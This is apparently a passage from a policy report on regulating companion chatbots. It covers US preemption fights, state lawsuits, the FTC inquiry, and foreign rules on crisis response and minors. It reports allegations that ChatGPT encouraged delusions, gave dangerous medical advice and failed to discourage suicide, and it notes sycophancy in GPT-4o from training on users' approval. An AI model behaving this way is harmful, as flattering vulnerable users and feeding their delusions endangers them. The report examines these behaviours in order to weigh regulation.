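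The White House has been trying to override state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025, but the order recommended that Congress leave child-safety laws alone. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, and states kept legislating. In June 2026 the administration offered to support federal online-safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). A bipartisan House draft that month would have overridden state laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override with a federal duty of care for AI companies (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan, 2026).

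None of these drafts has become law, so the state statutes remain in force. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of laws. The effect of any federal override on chatbot users will depend on its wording. A law that replaced SB 243 with a vague federal duty would give suicidal adults in California less protection than they have today.

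### What regulators have done

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court is reported to have ruled on the allegations.

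These cases rest on consumer-protection law, which generally forbids businesses to deceive customers or treat them unfairly. A state can usually win without proving that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a case like *Raine*. It could show instead that what OpenAI told parents about ChatGPT's safety contradicted its own test results. OpenAI might answer that "safe" is a general description, not a factual promise, or that it disclosed the limits of its safeguards. A judge could order changes to the product as well as penalties, so a state's victory might affect more users than a family's.

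Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging the company had put children at risk. The company said safety was its highest priority, and it had already barred minors from open-ended chats. Its bankruptcy automatically pauses private lawsuits, but that pause generally does not stop a government from enforcing consumer-protection law. Kentucky can therefore seek an order and a penalty, though it cannot simply collect the penalty ahead of other creditors.

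The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits, and make money from engagement. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. OpenAI said it would engage constructively, and Character.AI said it looked forward to working with the agency.

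The FTC does not appear to have published its findings. Its studies of this kind often take years. Its study of social media and video streaming, for example, began in 2020 and was released in 2024. The delay is unfortunate because the companies' answers could include the information outsiders most lack, such as how often their detectors miss a child in danger.

### Rules outside the United States

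China has the most direct rules on emotional dependence. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required companies to have a human take over the conversation and to contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user explicitly stated an intention to commit suicide.

| Jurisdiction | Crisis | Dependence | Minors |
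|---|---|---|---|
| China (December 2025 draft) | A human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Companies watch for signs of dependence and remind users to pause after two hours | A guardian must consent to emotional companionship |
| EU AI Act | No crisis protocol | Bans some manipulation that causes significant harm | Bans exploiting vulnerability due to age |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Services within its scope must act against content that illegally encourages suicide | No specific rule | Those services must protect children from content promoting suicide or self-harm |
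| Australia's industry codes | No human takeover | No specific rule | Age checks to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors |

In the earlier example, the Chinese draft would do far more for the man than either American law, since someone would actually talk to him. It would also do so whether or not he wanted it, which raises the same objections as alerts to relatives. Staffing would be expensive. If 1.8 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI's estimate implies for ChatGPT's current size, and each needed half an hour with a member of staff working 40 hours a week:

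1,800,000 × 0.5 ÷ 40 = 22,500 full-time staff

A company as large as OpenAI could probably afford this, though false alarms would add to the cost. A worker with half an hour per case and more cases waiting might not be much help.

The EU AI Act does not require crisis referrals. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that distorts a person's behaviour and causes significant harm, either by using purposefully manipulative techniques or by exploiting vulnerability due to age or disability. The ban on exploitation could protect some people with a psychotic illness, if a regulator accepts the illness as a disability and a chatbot's agreement with their delusions as exploitation. The ban on manipulation fits sycophancy poorly, because OpenAI did not set out to manipulate anyone when it trained GPT-4o on users' approval. The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an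 AI unless this is obvious.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search engines and content that users share. Ofcom, the regulator, has explained that the Act covers chatbots that search the web and chatbots on services where users can share characters they have created. A private conversation with a chatbot of neither kind can fall outside the Act, even if the conversation is about suicide. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

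Australia's codes, which began to apply to AI companions in March 2026, focus on harmful material. They require age checks where a companion chatbot could expose minors to sexual content or to material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but they do not protect adults. Companies that break the codes risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

### Whether any rule has changed outcomes

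No published study shows that a chatbot law has reduced suicides, psychosis or emergency visits. The oldest crisis law is only 13 months old. Companies also tend to change a chatbot for the whole country at once, so comparing New York with a state that has no such law would reveal little. Any national improvement since late 2025 could equally have come from newer models.

The first official figures on crisis referrals by chatbots should come from California. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the office will publish the data. A high count could mean that a company's software catches nearly everyone at risk, or that it reacts to figures of speech such as "dying of boredom". The count will not show how many suicidal users the software missed, or whether anyone who received a referral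 called. A required audit of unflagged conversations would be more useful, though it would intrude further on users' privacy.

Companies have changed their products, which is weaker but still useful evidence. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors after lawsuits and during an FTC investigation, and Slingshot kept Ash out of Illinois. Nobody has reported what happened to the people who lost access. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* warns that some liability laws meant to protect young people could create new problems.
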